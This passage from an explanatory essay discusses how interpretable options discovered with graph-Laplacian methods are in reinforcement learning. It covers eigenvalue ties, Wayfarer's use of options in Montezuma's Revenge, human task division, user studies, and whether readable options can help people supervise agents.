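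Repeated eigenvalues are common in a square room. Each eigenvalue is the sum of one number for the horizontal direction and one for the vertical, and swapping the directions gives the same sum, so at least 90 of the 100 eigenvalues are repeated. The normalised Laplacian that Machado and colleagues used for their grids has different eigenvalues but the same symmetry.

Making the room 11 cells long breaks the tie by lowering the eigenvalue of the smoothest pattern along the longer side to about 0.081. A network can still easily mix the two patterns, because an equal mixture has a total squared change of about 0.089, only a tenth more than the correct answer, and small training errors can hide that difference. In the six-state example, where the eigenvalues are 0.44 and 3, an equal mixture has a total almost four times the correct one. Eigenfunctions are therefore most reproducible where the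 eigenvalues are far apart.

### Predicting the agent from its options

Knowing what the options do is not enough to predict what an agent will do if it can also choose primitive actions. Lintunen and Machado measured how often Wayfarer prefers options in one run of Montezuma's Revenge. At regular points in the first 100 million frames, they took the stored observations, sorted them by room, and computed the share for which the main network rated an option highest. A random choice among the ten options and 18 joystick moves would be an option 10/28 of the time, or about 36%.

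Their heat map shows that the network strongly preferred options in a room soon after the agent discovered it, then shifted towards primitive actions as the room became familiar. They think the agent first uses options to reach new places and then learns to make the same moves directly.

The way Wayfarer stores its experience makes this shift possible. When the agent starts an option, it records that choice for the first step only, and for each later step it records the joystick move that the option made. A five-step option therefore gives the main network one example of choosing the option and four of individual moves. If those moves lead to points, their estimated values rise, and the agent can later choose them without the option.

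A person who named all ten options would therefore understand the agent best while it was still learning a room. Once it knows the room well, the agent relies more on single moves, which a neural network chooses, and the option names do not explain those choices.

The shares count how often the agent preferred options, not how long options ran. If the agent chose options in 36% of its decisions, they would control about 74% of its steps, because each lasts five steps on average. The measurement also includes observations recorded while an option was running, when the main network had no choice to make.

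Wayfarer's behaviour would be partly unpredictable even to someone who knew everything about it. Noise in its main network often switches the choice between an option and a primitive action. Options also end at random, and only about 11% are still running after ten steps.

The scores were easier to predict in one case from Chandrasekar and Machado. The first eigenfunction of the four-legged robot controls whether it stands upright or collapses. All four of the robot's tasks reward an upright body. Standing rewards nothing else, jumping also rewards height, and walking and running multiply the reward for being upright by a reward for speed. When the agent used only this eigenfunction, it averaged 933 for standing, 778 for jumping, 519 for walking and 475 for running. Chandrasekar and Machado worked out the explanation after seeing these scores, but someone who had watched the two behaviours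 and read the reward formulas could have ranked the tasks beforehand.

### How people divide the same tasks

People tend to divide a route at its bottlenecks. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (2014), Alec Solway and colleagues defined the best way to split up a set of tasks. As Machado and colleagues summarise it, the best division minimises the geometric mean number of attempts an agent needs to discover the solution to any of the tasks. Solway and colleagues' four experiments suggested that people find such divisions without being told to.

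In the six-state example, the options from the second eigenvector end in the outer states 1, 2, 5 and 6, whereas a person would probably pick state 3 or 4 as a subgoal. States 3 and 4 are each on the shortest path for 12 of the 20 journeys between the other five states, and the outer states are on none. In the four-room grid, someone who expected the agent to stop at doorways would be wrong about the first four eigenoptions.

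An eigenoption such as "go to the far corner" is as easy to understand as "go to the doorway", but people wouldn't normally divide a house that way. This mismatch is partly why eigenoptions help random exploration while doorway options hinder it.

Later work suggests that bottlenecks are only part of how people divide tasks. In 2025, Carlos Correa and colleagues asked participants to write short programs that produced a sequence of moves, so that their subroutines were visible. People reused subroutines more than a preference for short programs would predict. Discovering options from the Laplacian doesn't favor reuse, because each eigenoption follows a pattern in the state graph whether or not the same sequence of moves is useful elsewhere.

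### Tests with people

No published study seems to have asked people to name Laplacian options or to predict an agent's behavior from them. The researchers who built the methods wrote the published descriptions and chose which options to show.

The closest experiment studies behaviours that were not discovered from the graph Laplacian. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, start with a vocabulary the user understands. In a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, it includes whether the player is next to the monster and whether the monster is alive. The algorithm gives the agent random tasks and translates the states the agent passes through into this vocabulary. Each change in the translated description becomes a candidate capability. The algorithm then has the agent try to move between chosen states to find out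 what each capability requires and changes.

One result, in plain words, is that a player next to a living monster can defeat it. In user studies, people found such descriptions easier to understand and reason with than the agent's keystrokes.

Every capability found this way has a description because the algorithm looks only for changes that the vocabulary can express, so it would miss anything the vocabulary leaves out. Laplacian methods, by contrast, can find a behaviour that nobody has a word for. The two could be combined by running each eigenoption from many states and recording what changed in the user's terms. However, Verma and colleagues assume that the same actions always have the same result, which isn't true of Wayfarer's options because they end at random.

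Evidence that subgoals help people also comes from advice systems. *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) reports an experiment with 105 people, 15 in each group, who played two games with help from a system that recommended actions. Those who also received explanations based on subgoals from an optimal system did best, and significantly better than those who saw only the recommendations. But they used the subgoals to choose their own actions, which is a different task from predicting what an agent will do.

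Researchers have already tested how well people can predict an agent's actions. In *RACCER* (2023), participants studied ten states with explanations of what the agent did, then predicted its action in ten states without explanations. The explanations were counterfactual, meaning they described how a state would have to differ for the agent to act differently. Explanations designed for reinforcement learning led to better predictions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared four groups. One saw only the agent's actions and their results, two also saw a different kind of explanation each, and the last saw both kinds.

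A test of discovered options could use the same design. One group would see only the agent's moves, another would also see clips of its options, and a third would see the name of each option as the agent chose it. Including an agent with hand-written options would show whether discovered options make an agent harder to follow.

Some researchers compare discovered skills with labels instead of asking people. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) splits recordings of play into skills without using the Laplacian, and tests the results in Minecraft and in Craftax, a simpler game inspired by it. A program produced the labels from events such as picking up wood or making a tool. The score for each skill is the number of steps that both the algorithm and the labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. These scores are then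 averaged over skills.

The score depends on whether the researchers match discovered skills to labels separately for each recording or use one matching for all recordings.

| Recordings | Number of labelled skills | New matching for each recording | One matching for all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, making a stone pickaxe in a fixed order | 5 | 67% | 65% |
| Craftax, six different goals | 5 | 71% | 53% |
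| Minecraft, similar skills grouped together | 14 | 43% | 33% |
| Minecraft, all skills separate | 44 | 49% | 12% |

The last column matters more for interpreting the skills, because a skill's name is useful only if it means the same thing in every recording. In the full Minecraft test, the algorithm often found sensible pieces of a recording, but skill 7 might refer to different activities in different recordings.

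Harvey and colleagues also arrange the skills into a tree for each recording and write that these hierarchies offer some transparency. In the full Minecraft test, the trees averaged 283 nodes, compared with 23 for trees built from the labels. Grouping similar skills reduced the average to 84, which they judged from their own inspection to be small enough to visualise and understand.

### Options as a way to oversee agents

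Klissarov and colleagues see readable options as a way to supervise capable agents. If a robot plans to reach the stairs and go down to the first floor, a supervisor who understands that plan can correct it in the same terms. The researchers also say that understanding an agent's decisions will matter more as its actions have more serious consequences.

For this argument to apply to discovered options, each name has to stay accurate. The ladder and rope options in Montezuma's Revenge behaved similarly in new rooms, which is encouraging. But Wayfarer keeps changing its options throughout training, so someone would have to recheck the names whenever the agent learned. Freezing the options avoids this. The Laplacian Keyboard freezes its options when it starts a new task, but it then chooses from a continuous range of behaviours, which nobody could name one by one.

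Giving the agent fewer behaviours to choose from would make it easier to follow but could hurt its performance. With one eigenfunction, the Laplacian Keyboard has only two behaviours, which a person can learn quickly. Before any further training on the tasks, Chandrasekar and Machado's two-legged walker scored an average of 42 with one eigenfunction and 588 with 50. The four-legged robot was the exception and did best with one.

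The agent also has to act mainly through its options. A supervisor who saw only the names of Wayfarer's options would miss the primitive actions that make up much of what it does in familiar rooms. Forbidding primitive actions would solve this, but the best policy might need them.

Wayfarer's options last a third of a second on average, which is too short for a supervisor to read an option's name, judge it and intervene. Longer options would give supervisors time to do this, provided they could interrupt an option that was going wrong.

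Finally, the supervisor may need to know why the agent chose an option. NEXUS and MaestroMotif are designed to show this through rules or code that a person can read. Wayfarer chooses whichever option or move has the highest estimated value, and the estimates do not include a reason.

An option can have a problem that its name doesn't reveal. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which may fail when a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle. A supervisor who sees only "open the door" wouldn't learn about the problem until the robot failed to get through.
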